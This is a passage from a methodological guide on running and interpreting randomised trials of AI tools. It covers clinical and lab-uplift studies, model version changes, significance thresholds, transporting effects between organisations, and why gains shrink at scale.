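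Users are not responsible for the whole gap of about 60 points, because the model alone received a complete, tidy description written by doctors, which no patient at home has. A chatbot that asked better questions might recover some of the missing information, and researchers could measure how much by adding an arm with the same model and an interface that asks questions. Bean and colleagues' results apply to three models from 2024 in a particular chat interface. Newer models may handle vague messages better, but only another trial with people would show whether they do.

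### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons, so researchers have tested whether AI helps novices with harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

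Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected an effect, so the similar rates are weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. With the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

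Other measures were more favourable to AI. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it, and people with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner. A statistical model fitted after the trial estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't show that the AI models were useless.

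Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the random assignment. This was a good choice because it meant the course didn't contribute to the difference between the groups. The result therefore applies to people who have had some training. Even so, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, but they may have used it more because they were struggling.

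Models of the same generation have produced much larger gains on computer-based tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one such study, in which 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks with models that included o3 and Claude Opus 4, both of which were available in the laboratory trial. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of working in a laboratory. But reports of how much AI helps novices should specify what the novices were doing.

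While designing the small trial reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly fell back on text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, with text prompts and a mode for longer research, and the problems mostly went away. Because they changed the model and the interface together, nobody can tell which change helped. The answers from o1 were so long that reading them slowed people down.

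In the trial, three of five people with o1 completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes with their prompts, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. The researchers argue that studies like this should describe how people use AI instead of testing for statistical significance. That is sensible for a trial of ten people, and watching them exposed a problem that would have spoiled a larger trial. Larger trials still have reason to measure the effect, because a description of how people use a tool can't show how often it helps.

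### Updates, leaks and learning

Unlike a drug, an AI product may change during a trial. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The comparison between the groups remained fair because both worked over the same dates. But the result is the effect of access to whatever three companies offered that summer, not the effect of any one model. If an update halfway through a trial raises a tool's effect from 4 points to 12, the average of 8 is too high for the old version and too low for the new one.

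Pinning the version prevents this, and the 2026 guidelines recommend it. But the pinned model may be obsolete by the time the results appear. A company that will buy a constantly updated product may prefer to let it change during the trial, record the date of each update and enrol people in waves, so that it can estimate the effect of each version separately.

People in the control group can also get AI elsewhere. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the study's devices, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI tools occasionally. Excluding those 4 didn't change the conclusions. The problem would be much worse in an ordinary office. If 90% of the people with access use the tool and 30% of the control group use something equivalent, the measured effect shrinks to 60% of its full size, and the trial needs about 2.8 times (1/0.6²) as many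 people to detect it.

The guidelines therefore call for activity logs or similar tracking in both groups, and for reporting the intention-to-treat effect as the main result. Logs on work computers miss AI use on private phones, so an anonymous survey at the end is worth adding. Banning AI for the control group widens the difference in AI use between the groups, but it may make the comparison unrealistic if staff already use AI every day.

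Colleagues can also pass on the benefits, for example by sharing a good checklist. The usual remedy is to assign whole teams, but members of a team tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the team size and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between teams. With teams of ten and ρ = 0.05, the trial needs 45% more people. Hong and colleagues avoided this cost by putting the two groups in separate rooms and blocking email and messaging, which few employers could do.

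People learn during a trial, so its length matters. A one-hour session can't show what doctors would do after a month of practice, and early enthusiasm can make a tool look better than it is. In the laboratory trial, people with AI rated it as less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. An evaluator can set aside an induction period in advance and report results week by week. A trial in which each person alternates between weeks with and without AI needs fewer participants, but it works badly if they remember what the tool taught them, as clinicians in the Nairobi study by Korom and colleagues apparently did.

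### What strict standards would cost

The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. This lowers the chance that a tool with no effect will appear to have one from 5% to 0.5%. The reasons given are that early studies set precedents in a new field, and that researchers can analyse their data in many ways until something looks significant. The guidelines allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for very large preregistered trials.

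They also advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The standard formula for the number of people in each of two groups is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, z₁ depends on the threshold (1.96 for 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005), and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At 0.005, a trial needs about 330 people in total for an effect of 0.4 and 590 for an effect of 0.3. At 0.05, it would need about 200 and 350. The stricter threshold therefore adds about 70%.

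That is affordable for trials with written cases. Goh and colleagues designed their trial of 50 doctors to detect a difference of 8 points, and paid residents $100 and senior doctors up to $200. The table scales up their numbers and includes only these payments, not the cost of grading.

| What the trial should detect | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| A gain of 8 points | 50 doctors, $7,600 | 85 doctors, $13,000 |
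| A gain of 4 points | 200 doctors, $30,000 | 340 doctors, $52,000 |
| A 4-point difference between two gains | 800 doctors, $122,000 | 1,360 doctors, $207,000 |

Trying to detect smaller effects and interactions raises the cost of a trial far more than the threshold does. Recruiting 1,360 doctors would probably be harder than paying them.

If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a laboratory trial would need about 640 participants to detect a doubling of that rate at a significance threshold of 0.05, and about 1,090 at 0.005. At 156 hours per participant, the larger trial would use 170,000 hours of laboratory time, seven times as much as the 2025 trial. An easier task or a measure of partial progress would be a better use of the money.

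A strict significance threshold is also a poor fit for questions about danger. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at a threshold of 0.05 has only a 50% chance at 0.005. For a government that wants to know whether AI helps people make weapons, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm.

The threshold also doesn't guard against design problems. The main results of Everett and colleagues pass it easily, with p-values of 0.00039 and 0.0000033, but their trial had no arm with ordinary ChatGPT. For this kind of problem, another guideline recommends giving both groups identical interfaces, with the AI features switched off for the control group. That design is right for isolating the effect of the AI, but not for deciding whether to buy the whole product.

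The guidelines state that they are demanding and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They reject partial adoption because a strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. That is a good reason to disclose any gaps, but it doesn't justify a small team skipping the items that take little effort, such as recording the model version, choosing the main outcome in advance and not telling graders which participants used AI.

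The law firm can't recruit more solicitors for its trial. With 100 in each group, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40 standard deviations at a significance threshold of 0.05, or 0.52 standard deviations at a threshold of 0.005. If it can cancel the subscription after a year, it should use 0.05 and check again before renewing.

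## Carrying a result to another organisation or configuration

In the law firm's trial, the assistant and everything that came with it added 10 points. A second firm has different clients and messier records. It can't tell from the trial whether it would gain the same 10 points, however many solicitors took part, because they all worked at the first firm.

### What a trial's average describes

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, point out that a trial estimates the average effect among the people who took part. Those people are rarely a random sample of any wider group, and are more often whoever was available and agreed to join. Applying the average to anyone else requires a further argument, which random assignment doesn't supply.

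They also object to asking whether a result "has external validity", because the question allows only a yes or a no. A result that fails to repeat elsewhere can still be useful if the failure shows what the treatment depends on, and a result can repeat many times without justifying a prediction about the next place. They borrow Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects food every morning because the farmer has always brought it, until Christmas, when he wrings its neck. The chicken needed to know why the farmer was feeding it, and a randomised trial on the earlier mornings would have supported its mistaken forecast.

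The RAND health insurance experiment found that medical spending fell by 0.1% to 0.2% for each 1% rise in what patients paid. According to Deaton and Cartwright, health policy designers have treated this figure as a universal constant ever since, although researchers have argued that recent studies don't reproduce it.

### Support factors

Knowing why a treatment worked largely means knowing its support factors, the conditions a cause needs to produce its effect. A television left on can burn a house down, but only if there is also something like faulty wiring and material that catches fire, so most televisions left on do no harm.

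Deaton and Cartwright apply the idea to programmes that pay poor families to send their children to school or take them to a clinic. Such a programme works only if parents want the money and don't strongly object to schooling or vaccination, and a nearby school or clinic has enough staff. These conditions hold in many countries, so the programmes often succeed. Where there is no working clinic, the payments can't improve children's health through clinic visits. Even for school attendance, where the evidence is strongest, 29 estimates of the effect from different countries range from −8 to +38 percentage points.

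In symbols, the effect on person i is

βᵢ = θ(wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the list of that person's support factors and θ converts them into an effect. Two organisations get the same average effect only if θ(w) has the same average in both.

Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs by changing the code, running the project's automated tests and trying again whenever a test fails. It saves developers 30 minutes per bug in projects with good tests, but nothing in projects without tests, because developers there have to check every change by hand. With the same model and harness, a company with tests for 90% of its bugs would save an average of 27 minutes per bug, and a company with tests for 10% would save 3.

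The support factors can also change with the configuration. A harness that makes the model write its own tests first might not need existing tests, but it would need a developer who can judge whether the new ones check the right behaviour. In the kettle case, write access was a support factor for the better model.

### Are other methods any safer?

A common reply to Deaton and Cartwright is that every kind of study has this problem. The epidemiologists Etsuji Suzuki and Tyler VanderWeele wrote that other methods "have all of those problems, plus problems of their own". If the law firm had let solicitors choose whether to use the assistant, its results would still describe only one firm, and would also combine the assistant's effect with the enthusiasm of the solicitors who chose it.

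In *Comments On*, a commentary on their paper, Imbens (2018) is "more sanguine" about how economists use experiments. He credits the growing attention to research design since the 1980s with making empirical work far more credible, and worries that the paper could undo some of that progress. Imbens (2009) made a fuller case in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, a reply to an earlier paper by Deaton. He imagines that California is considering smaller classes and has a randomised trial from Tennessee and non-randomised studies from Israel and Connecticut. None of them answers California's question, but Imbens would let all three change his estimate. Connecticut's study is the closest match to California, while Tennessee's gives the most reliable evidence that smaller classes caused the improvement.

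Imbens also argues that repeating a trial in varied places teaches more than repeating an observational study, in which researchers don't control who gets the treatment. Trials in different states show how much the effect varies, whereas observational studies may agree only because they share a bias. This argument applies strongly to AI pilots. If ten companies each compare keen early users with everyone else, all ten will probably overstate the benefit, so their agreement will be weak evidence of its true size.

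Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on RCTs*, answer that whether a trial is best depends on the question. They say trials "have no privilege at all" outside the group studied. In their original paper, they argue that an observational study with credible corrections and a larger, more relevant sample may sometimes give a better estimate than a trial. Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, disputes their criticisms of randomisation but says he likes their section on generalising much more.

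The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Imbens doesn't claim that a trial's average applies everywhere, and Deaton and Cartwright say trial results can be extremely useful once researchers combine them with other knowledge. The second law firm should therefore use the trial, but it needs to find out how the two firms differ.

### Units, treatments, outcomes and settings

A 2002 textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell offers a way to organise that search, by checking whether a causal relationship holds across different units (usually people), treatments, outcomes and settings. The table applies this to the law firm.

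| Dimension | In the trial | Possible difference at the second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 200 solicitors reviewing contracts | More trainees |
| Treatments | One model version with a viewer, a course and a second check | A newer model, or no second check |
| Outcomes | Planted problem clauses caught | Hours spent, or disputes with clients |
| Settings | Ordinary search tools as the alternative | A rival AI assistant already in use |

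*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adopts this scheme and advises treating a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration", not about AI in general. Cook (2018), commenting on Deaton and Cartwright, lists 26 assumptions behind calling a single trial a gold standard.

It is easy to overlook how a study measures its outcome. Deaton and Cartwright note that an average effect can change sign depending on whether researchers measure it in absolute or proportional terms. Suppose an assistant cuts a 10-minute review to 5 minutes but lengthens a 100-minute review to 110. The average percentage change is a 20% fall, but the average time rises by 2.5 minutes. A supplier could accurately quote the first figure and a critic the second.

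A different setting can also change the tasks an AI model is given. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what users type may depend on the interface, the workflow and the model's earlier replies. Two firms with identical contracts may therefore give the model quite different requests.

### Recalculating the average for another firm

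If the trial reports effects separately for different groups, the second firm can sometimes adjust the average effect to its own circumstances. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is legitimate. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that researchers usually list "threats" to generalising but rarely state the assumptions that would permit it.

Their simplest example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results a researcher wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. The transport formula is

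P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, z is an age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The term do(x) means that the researcher sets the treatment, as in a trial, instead of observing who chose it. The researcher takes the Los Angeles results for each age group, weights them by that group's share of New York's population, and adds them up across all age groups.

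The same formula works for average effects. Suppose an assistant helps staff answer clients' questions, and reviewers mark the answers out of 100. The assistant raises the score by 12 points when it is connected to the company's records and looks up the facts, but lowers it by 2 points when it isn't connected and guesses. Records were connected for 80% of tasks in the trial, compared with 20% at the second firm.

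- Trial: 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (−2) = 9.2 points
- Second firm: 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.8 points

A firm that relied on the headline figure would expect more than eleven times the gain it should, even though the model is the same in both places. The assistant has no net effect on answers when one task in seven has connected records, so a firm with a smaller share should expect it to make answers worse.

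The separate effects are more useful than either average. If the second firm switched the assistant on only for tasks with connected records, its average gain across all tasks would be 2.4 points instead of 0.8. But it can't conclude that connecting the rest of its records would produce a 12-point gain on the other tasks. The trial randomly assigned the assistant but not the connections, so the unconnected tasks may be harder for other reasons.

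The adjusted estimate is also less certain. Suppose the trial had 1,000 tasks, half of them done with the assistant, and scores within each type of task had a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% interval for the trial's average would run from about 6.7 to 11.7. The interval for the second firm would run from −3.7 to 5.3, because most of its work resembles the 200 unconnected tasks, which the trial measured less precisely.

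Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, tested such adjustments in a simulation of AI-assisted code review. They assumed that the AI helped inexperienced developers most and that these developers were easier to recruit. The true average gain across 1,000 simulated developers was 16.7 points, but only about 175 took part in each trial. Over 50 simulated trials, the unadjusted difference greatly overestimated the gain. Reweighting the participants brought the estimates close to the truth but left them unstable. Predicting each developer's result with and without AI, then averaging over the whole population, was more accurate and steadier. Experience was the only thing that changed the AI's effect in this simulation, so it shows that the methods can work when their assumptions hold,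 but not how often those assumptions hold in real companies.

### The assumptions, and how one can fail

The calculation for the second firm depends on four assumptions:

- The effects of +12 and −2 are the same at both firms. Nothing else that changes the effect differs between them once records are taken into account.
- The trial included every type of task that the second firm has. As Frattini and colleagues note, no statistical method can recover the effect for a group with no chance of being in the trial.
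- The firm has measured its 20% correctly, and using the assistant doesn't change it. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a factor affected by the treatment needs a different formula.
- Both firms use the same model and configuration.

The first is the hardest to check. Suppose that 90% of the connected tasks in the trial used up-to-date records, where the assistant added 14 points, and 10% used outdated ones, where it subtracted 6. That gives the 12-point average. At the second firm, half of the connected tasks use outdated records, so the assistant adds an average of only 4 points to connected tasks. The firm's overall effect is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−2), or −0.8 points. The formula wrongly predicted a small gain because nobody recorded how old the records were.

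"Connected" was a proxy for "connected to good records". Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the same problem with language skills as a proxy for age. Suppose age changes a treatment's effect but isn't measured, and language scores differ between Los Angeles and New York. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment if the ages are the same and New Yorkers simply learn languages younger, but it needs adjusting if the ages differ. We can't tell from the language scores alone which explanation is right.

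Their remedy is a selection diagram, a drawing of causes and effects with a marker wherever the two places might differ. Anyone who leaves a marker off part of the diagram is claiming that this part works the same way in both places. If the assistant's diagram had included a marker on "age of records", the firm would have known to measure it.

Deaton and Cartwright object that this brings back the detailed causal knowledge that trials are supposed to make unnecessary. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replies that the new assumptions are more manageable. Researchers may know little about why people choose a treatment but a lot about how two populations differ, especially when they did the recruiting. He adds that the theory is complete, meaning that if it yields no answer from the stated assumptions, no other method can without adding more. In *Reflections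 on RCTs*, Deaton and Cartwright recommend the method but point out that researchers must also know which things are the same, and that a diagram provides no evidence of that.

Both points apply to the second firm. Finding out how its records are connected is much easier than working out why some solicitors like AI, but someone still has to open a sample of the records and check the dates.

### Which organisations volunteer

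Organisations that agree to a trial may differ from the rest in unmeasured ways. The best evidence comes from Opower, a company that sends American households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses results from 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households at 58 electricity companies.

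Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101. Conditions for prediction were unusually good, since the letters were much the same everywhere and the first trials were spread across the country. Even after adjusting for differences between households, Allcott overestimated the savings by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of electricity use. Media reports had put the savings at around 2%, so the error was between a fifth and a third of that. In a national programme, this error would amount to $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

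The early results looked better for several reasons. Electricity companies in richer, more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many companies began with heavy users, who had more to save. Investor-owned companies tended to join later and got smaller effects. Starting with the most responsive customers makes commercial sense, so this pattern could arise without anyone hiding bad results. Allcott concludes that even 111 trials might not support an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

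Medicine has a similar problem. Trials of an operation to clear a neck artery used experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials succeeded, use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials.

Firms that volunteer for AI pilots are probably selected in much the same way. A firm is more likely to volunteer if it has well-connected data, enthusiastic managers and staff who can fix technical problems, all of which would tend to increase the benefit. Penda Health, for example, rewrote prompts and rebuilt its code during the first Nairobi study, which many clinics couldn't have done. Selection can also reduce the benefit. Allcott notes that innovative organisations may already have other effective programmes, leaving less for a new one to add, just as a rival AI assistant would at the law firm. Early pilots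 that a supplier arranges seem more likely to overestimate the benefit elsewhere than to underestimate it, though by how much is unknown. Few AI products stay the same for as long as Opower's letters, which barely changed across 111 trials.

A buyer can at least ask the supplier how many firms it approached, how many refused or dropped out, and what later customers achieved. Opower's founders, for example, talked to between 50 and 100 electricity companies to sign up the first ten.

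### What to adjust for and what to test again

*Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on medical trials, makes a distinction that also applies to AI. Reweighting can partly correct an estimate if only the mix of patients differs, but it isn't enough if the way patients respond has changed, for instance because standard care has improved.

| What differs | What to do | Why |
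|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Adjust | The trial can report effects by type of task |
| User experience | Adjust | The trial can report effects for novices and experts |
| Connected data | Adjust | The trial can cover tasks with and without it |
| Model version | Test again | The trial contains no results for the new model |
| Permissions | Test again | New actions bring new benefits and new errors |

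The first three adjustments work only if the trial included enough of each group and measured it well. This is difficult with experience, for example. Frattini and colleagues point out that someone who has worked twice as long isn't necessarily twice as experienced. They also advise researchers whose trial already has plenty of students to recruit a few senior engineers instead of many more students.

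A new model can change the effect in every group. Suppose the new version says it can't see the records, where the old one guessed, so the loss on unconnected tasks disappears. The second firm's expected gain would rise from 0.8 points to 2.4, even if the new model were no better on connected tasks. Nobody could have predicted this from the old trial. Adding the new model's benchmark gain to the old result would be no more reliable, since the ranking of two models can reverse when the harness changes.

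A system given new permissions needs a new test, because the old trial couldn't reveal mistakes that the system had no way to make. If an assistant could only draft emails in the trial, its record is little evidence of how often it would send one to the wrong client.

*Knowledge Decays* calls this problem "temporal validity" and argues that knowledge about online behaviour can become obsolete faster than researchers accumulate it. Running a full trial for every model update would be impractical, so a reasonable compromise is to rerun the stored reference tasks first and repeat the trial with people only if the answers differ noticeably.

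### A minimal local test

The second firm has two predictions, 9.2 points based on the trial's headline result and 0.8 points based on the adjusted calculation. It can find out which is closer with 200 ordinary tasks. The firm randomly chooses half of each person's connected tasks and half of their unconnected tasks to be done with the assistant, so that the two groups have similar staff and types of task. Someone who doesn't know which answers involved the assistant marks them all.

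The firm shouldn't skip the half without the assistant to save time, because that half is the comparison arm. If the firm only compared this month's scores with last month's, an easier set of questions could look like a benefit of the assistant. In the Opower data, Allcott found that randomised trials at other companies were still a better guide than non-experimental estimates from the same company.

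With the same standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 2.8. The midpoint between the two predictions is 5 points, so the firm could decide to buy the assistant if the estimated gain is at least 5. This rule wrongly rejects the assistant about 7% of the time if the true gain is 9.2, and wrongly accepts it equally often if the true gain is 0.8. This cut-off makes sense if the two mistakes are about equally bad, and a firm facing a long contract should set it higher.

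The firm should write down its stopping rule before the first task:

- Stop at once if the assistant causes serious harm, such as disclosing one client's documents to another.
- Check the scores once, after 100 tasks, and stop if the assistant's group is at least 8 points behind. If the assistant really made no difference, this would happen only about 2% of the time.
- Otherwise, finish all 200 tasks and apply the 5-point rule.

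Without a rule set in advance for when to stop, people tend to keep checking until they like the answer. Checking ten times at even intervals and stopping at the first result with p < 0.05 raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

This test is too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.8 points, which would take nearly 20,000 tasks. The firm can probably do without a gain that small. If it does buy the assistant, it can keep withholding it from a random tenth of tasks, so that it already has a comparison group when the supplier changes the model.

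## Estimating what survives when a pilot is scaled up

The second law firm's test covered only 200 tasks. If the firm gives the assistant to every office, the model stays the same, but the users, the support they get and the cost per task all change. Gains often shrink at this stage, either because the roll-out lacks something the pilot had or because the pilot's figure was too high from the start. A firm that can't tell which happened may blame the model in either case.

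### From health programmes to economics

Researchers who study how proven treatments reach ordinary practice call this shrinkage "voltage drop". *Implementing evidence-based interventions in health care* (Kilbourne, Neumann and colleagues, 2007) used the term for health programmes that did well in research settings and worse in community organisations. Kilbourne and colleagues suggested that these organisations delivered the programmes less faithfully and had too little guidance on adapting them to local patients. They proposed a package that lists the core elements every site must keep and options for the rest.

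Economists later brought in costs. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, define a programme's net effect on each person as

τ = T − C

where T is the benefit and C is the cost. Suppose an assistant saves £5 of staff time per case in a pilot and costs £1 to run. At full scale, the saving falls to £3.50 and the cost rises to £2.50. The benefit has fallen by 30%, but the net gain has fallen by 75%, from £4 to £1. Changes in benefits and costs can also offset each other, so Al-Ubaydli and colleagues accept that some programmes may do better at scale than in their pilots.

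John List, one of the three, presented these ideas to a wider audience in his 2022 book *The Voltage Effect*. It gives five causes of voltage drop: false positives, unrepresentative people, unrepresentative situations, spillovers and rising costs.

### The five causes and their AI counterparts

A false positive is a pilot whose apparent success is due to chance. According to the Center for Global Development's *Scaling Programs Effectively*, Chrysler piloted a wellness programme that seemed to reduce employees' absences, but three further pilots showed no effect.

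Choosing the best of several pilots makes false positives more likely. Suppose a company pilots AI tools that have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. On average, the best of five tools will appear to add 4.7 points, and the best of twenty will appear to add 7.5. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Engineers can cause the same problem within a single pilot by trying twenty hand-tuned prompts on the pilot's own cases and reporting the best score.

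Repeating the pilot helps guard against false positives. Suppose one tool in ten works, and a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a tool that works and a 5% chance of passing one that doesn't. After one successful trial, the probability that the tool works is 64%. After two, it is 97%, which meets the 95% standard that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest for adopting a policy.

The people in a pilot may also benefit more than everyone else. Those who expect a large benefit are easier and cheaper to recruit, so researchers can end up with an unusual group unintentionally. Early studies found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but a later study found no effect in a broader population, possibly because the early studies had concentrated on adolescent women. In an AI pilot, the unusual group is the enthusiasts. If they make up 20% of staff and gain 12 points each, while everyone else gains 2,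 a pilot in which only enthusiasts volunteer will show a gain of 12 points, but the average gain across the company will be 4. Organisations can select themselves in the same way, as Opower's early customers did.

The pilot's situation can be just as unusual. A programme of home visits to encourage young children's development had large benefits in Jamaica, where it reached fewer than 70 children. The effects were more than two thirds smaller among 700 children in Colombia, and smaller still among 70,000 in Peru. According to the Center for Global Development's review, the most likely reason is weaker training and supervision. But the Jamaican figures may also have covered only families who received visits, whereas the Colombian and Peruvian figures included families who declined them.

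An engineer on call is the AI counterpart of close supervision. During a pilot, someone from the supplier may repair a broken database connection within the hour. After the roll-out, the same fault goes to a helpdesk and might take three days to fix. The assistant gives worse answers in the meantime, though the model hasn't changed.

This kind of loss can occur even when the technology is identical. *Will It Scale?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a smart thermostat that promised to save energy by adjusting the heating when people were out. The engineers had based their expectations on the best configuration, but most customers undid the energy-saving settings, so the savings didn't appear at scale.

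Spillovers are effects that one person's treatment has on other people. Collins (2023), in *John List's The Voltage Effect*, retells an example from Uber, where List was chief economist. In a trial, $5 coupons led a group of riders to travel more, and the extra earnings more than covered the cost. When Uber offered the coupons widely, the surge in demand raised fares and waiting times. This put riders off, and the extra earnings didn't materialise.

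If ten solicitors at a law firm use an assistant to review contracts faster, the partners who sign off the reviews can absorb the extra work, but if all 200 use it, contracts may pile up and clients may wait as long as before. Spillovers can also make a pilot look less effective than it is. In one preschool trial, children in the comparison group gained more than half a standard deviation in test scores from having neighbours in the programme, which hid part of its benefit.

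Costs may rise when a pilot is scaled up because the pilot used resources that are scarce or were temporarily free. Scarcity can also reduce the benefit. When California reduced class sizes across the state, it had to hire many inexperienced teachers, which offset some of the gain from smaller classes. Costs can also fall, as they did for an American school-behaviour programme once states had their own trainers.

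AI pilots often have a generous computing budget, perhaps paid for by the supplier. Once the firm has to pay for every office, it may cut costs by lowering the model's reasoning effort or limiting the number of steps. Quality then drops, and users may blame the model.

Any one of these causes can ruin a roll-out, which is why List told UChicago News that scaling is "a weakest link problem".

### List's 2026 model

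List (2026), in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*, puts several of the causes into a formula. If the quality of a preschool programme falls by a share v at scale, its benefit is multiplied by

(1 − v)^(1 + β)

where β measures how strongly a child's existing skills help to build later ones. The exponent is greater than 1 because lower quality weakens early skills, and weaker early skills then hold back later learning. With List's example values, v = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the benefit falls to 55% of its pilot level. The pilot therefore overstates the benefit by a factor of about 1.8, although the paper gives 2.1.

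List also estimates that costs per child can be 50% to 200% higher at scale. Suppose a pilot returns $8 for every dollar spent. If the benefit falls by 45% and costs rise by 50%, the return is 8 × 0.55 / 1.5, or about $2.90. The programme is still worthwhile, but another use of the money could easily be better.

The model is useful for showing how moderate losses combine, but its numbers shouldn't be applied to AI. The exponent describes how children's skills develop over years, and an assistant drafting emails may involve no similar process. The paper also uses the range of 50% to 90% for both the share of results that lose voltage and the size of the loss, citing List's book each time. Collins finds most of the book's advice sensible but objects that its general lessons come from List's experience, not from experiments on scaling. A company therefore has no good reason to reduce every AI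 pilot's result by 50%.

List names false positives as a cause of voltage drop but leaves them out of the formula. They need a separate calculation.

### Correcting an estimate and losing an effect

Suppose a small pilot finds that an assistant raises the quality of staff's work by 8 points, with a standard error of 4. By the usual test, this is just statistically significant. Suppose also that trials of similar tools have found effects that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. These earlier results provide a prior, a statement of which effects were plausible before the pilot. The best estimate combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

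Weight on the pilot = 2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2

Best estimate = 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.6 points

The estimate shrinks by 80% because an 8-point result from a noisy pilot is more likely to come from chance than from a true effect four times the typical spread. A pilot with 16 times as many people would have a standard error of 1, and the same 8-point result would shrink only to 6.4. The estimate also depends on the prior. If similar tools had added 3 points on average, the best estimate from the small pilot would be 4.

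Now suppose the firm somehow knows that an assistant truly adds 10 points for the people in its pilot, all of whom use it. After the roll-out, only 60% of staff use it, and those who do get 70% of the benefit because they have less training and messier data:

10 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 4.2 points

If the firm repeated the small pilot with the same people and support, it should expect about 1.6 points, because the assistant was probably never adding 8. The fall from 8 to 1.6 therefore corrects the firm's estimate. The fall from 10 to 4.2 is a real loss, because the true effect in that pilot was 10, and the firm should expect 10 again if it repeated it.

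The remedies also differ. Better training might raise use from 60% to 80% and the gain from 4.2 points to 5.6. But training won't recover the other 6.4 points of the small pilot's estimate if they were only luck, and more data is needed to find out whether they were.

A firm that has only the 8-point estimate and expects the same difficulties after the roll-out should make both adjustments, which leaves 1.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.7 points. But it should not count a loss twice. A prior based on earlier roll-outs instead of pilots already reflects low use and poor support. If only 80% of people used the assistant in the pilot, the adjustment for use should be 0.6 / 0.8, not 0.6.

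### Nudges in journals and in government

The best evidence on how much of a drop is only a correction comes from research on nudges, which are small changes, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that influence people's choices without banning anything or significantly changing financial incentives. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected all 126 suitable trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged, such as getting a vaccination, by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals.

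*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that half of the nudges in the journals had fewer than about 480 people in the treated group, compared with about 10,000 for the nudge units. A typical journal study could reliably detect only an effect of 6.3 points or more. By a rough calculation, it would have needed to observe an effect of at least 4.4 points to get a significant result. If the true effect was 1.4 points, any such study that found a significant benefit would have overstated the effect at least threefold.

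This matters because many insignificant results never appear in journals. Papers whose best result was just above the usual threshold for significance were more than four times as common as papers whose best result was just below it. Journals rejected some of the missing studies, and researchers never wrote up others. The nudge units had kept a record of every trial, so none of theirs were missing.

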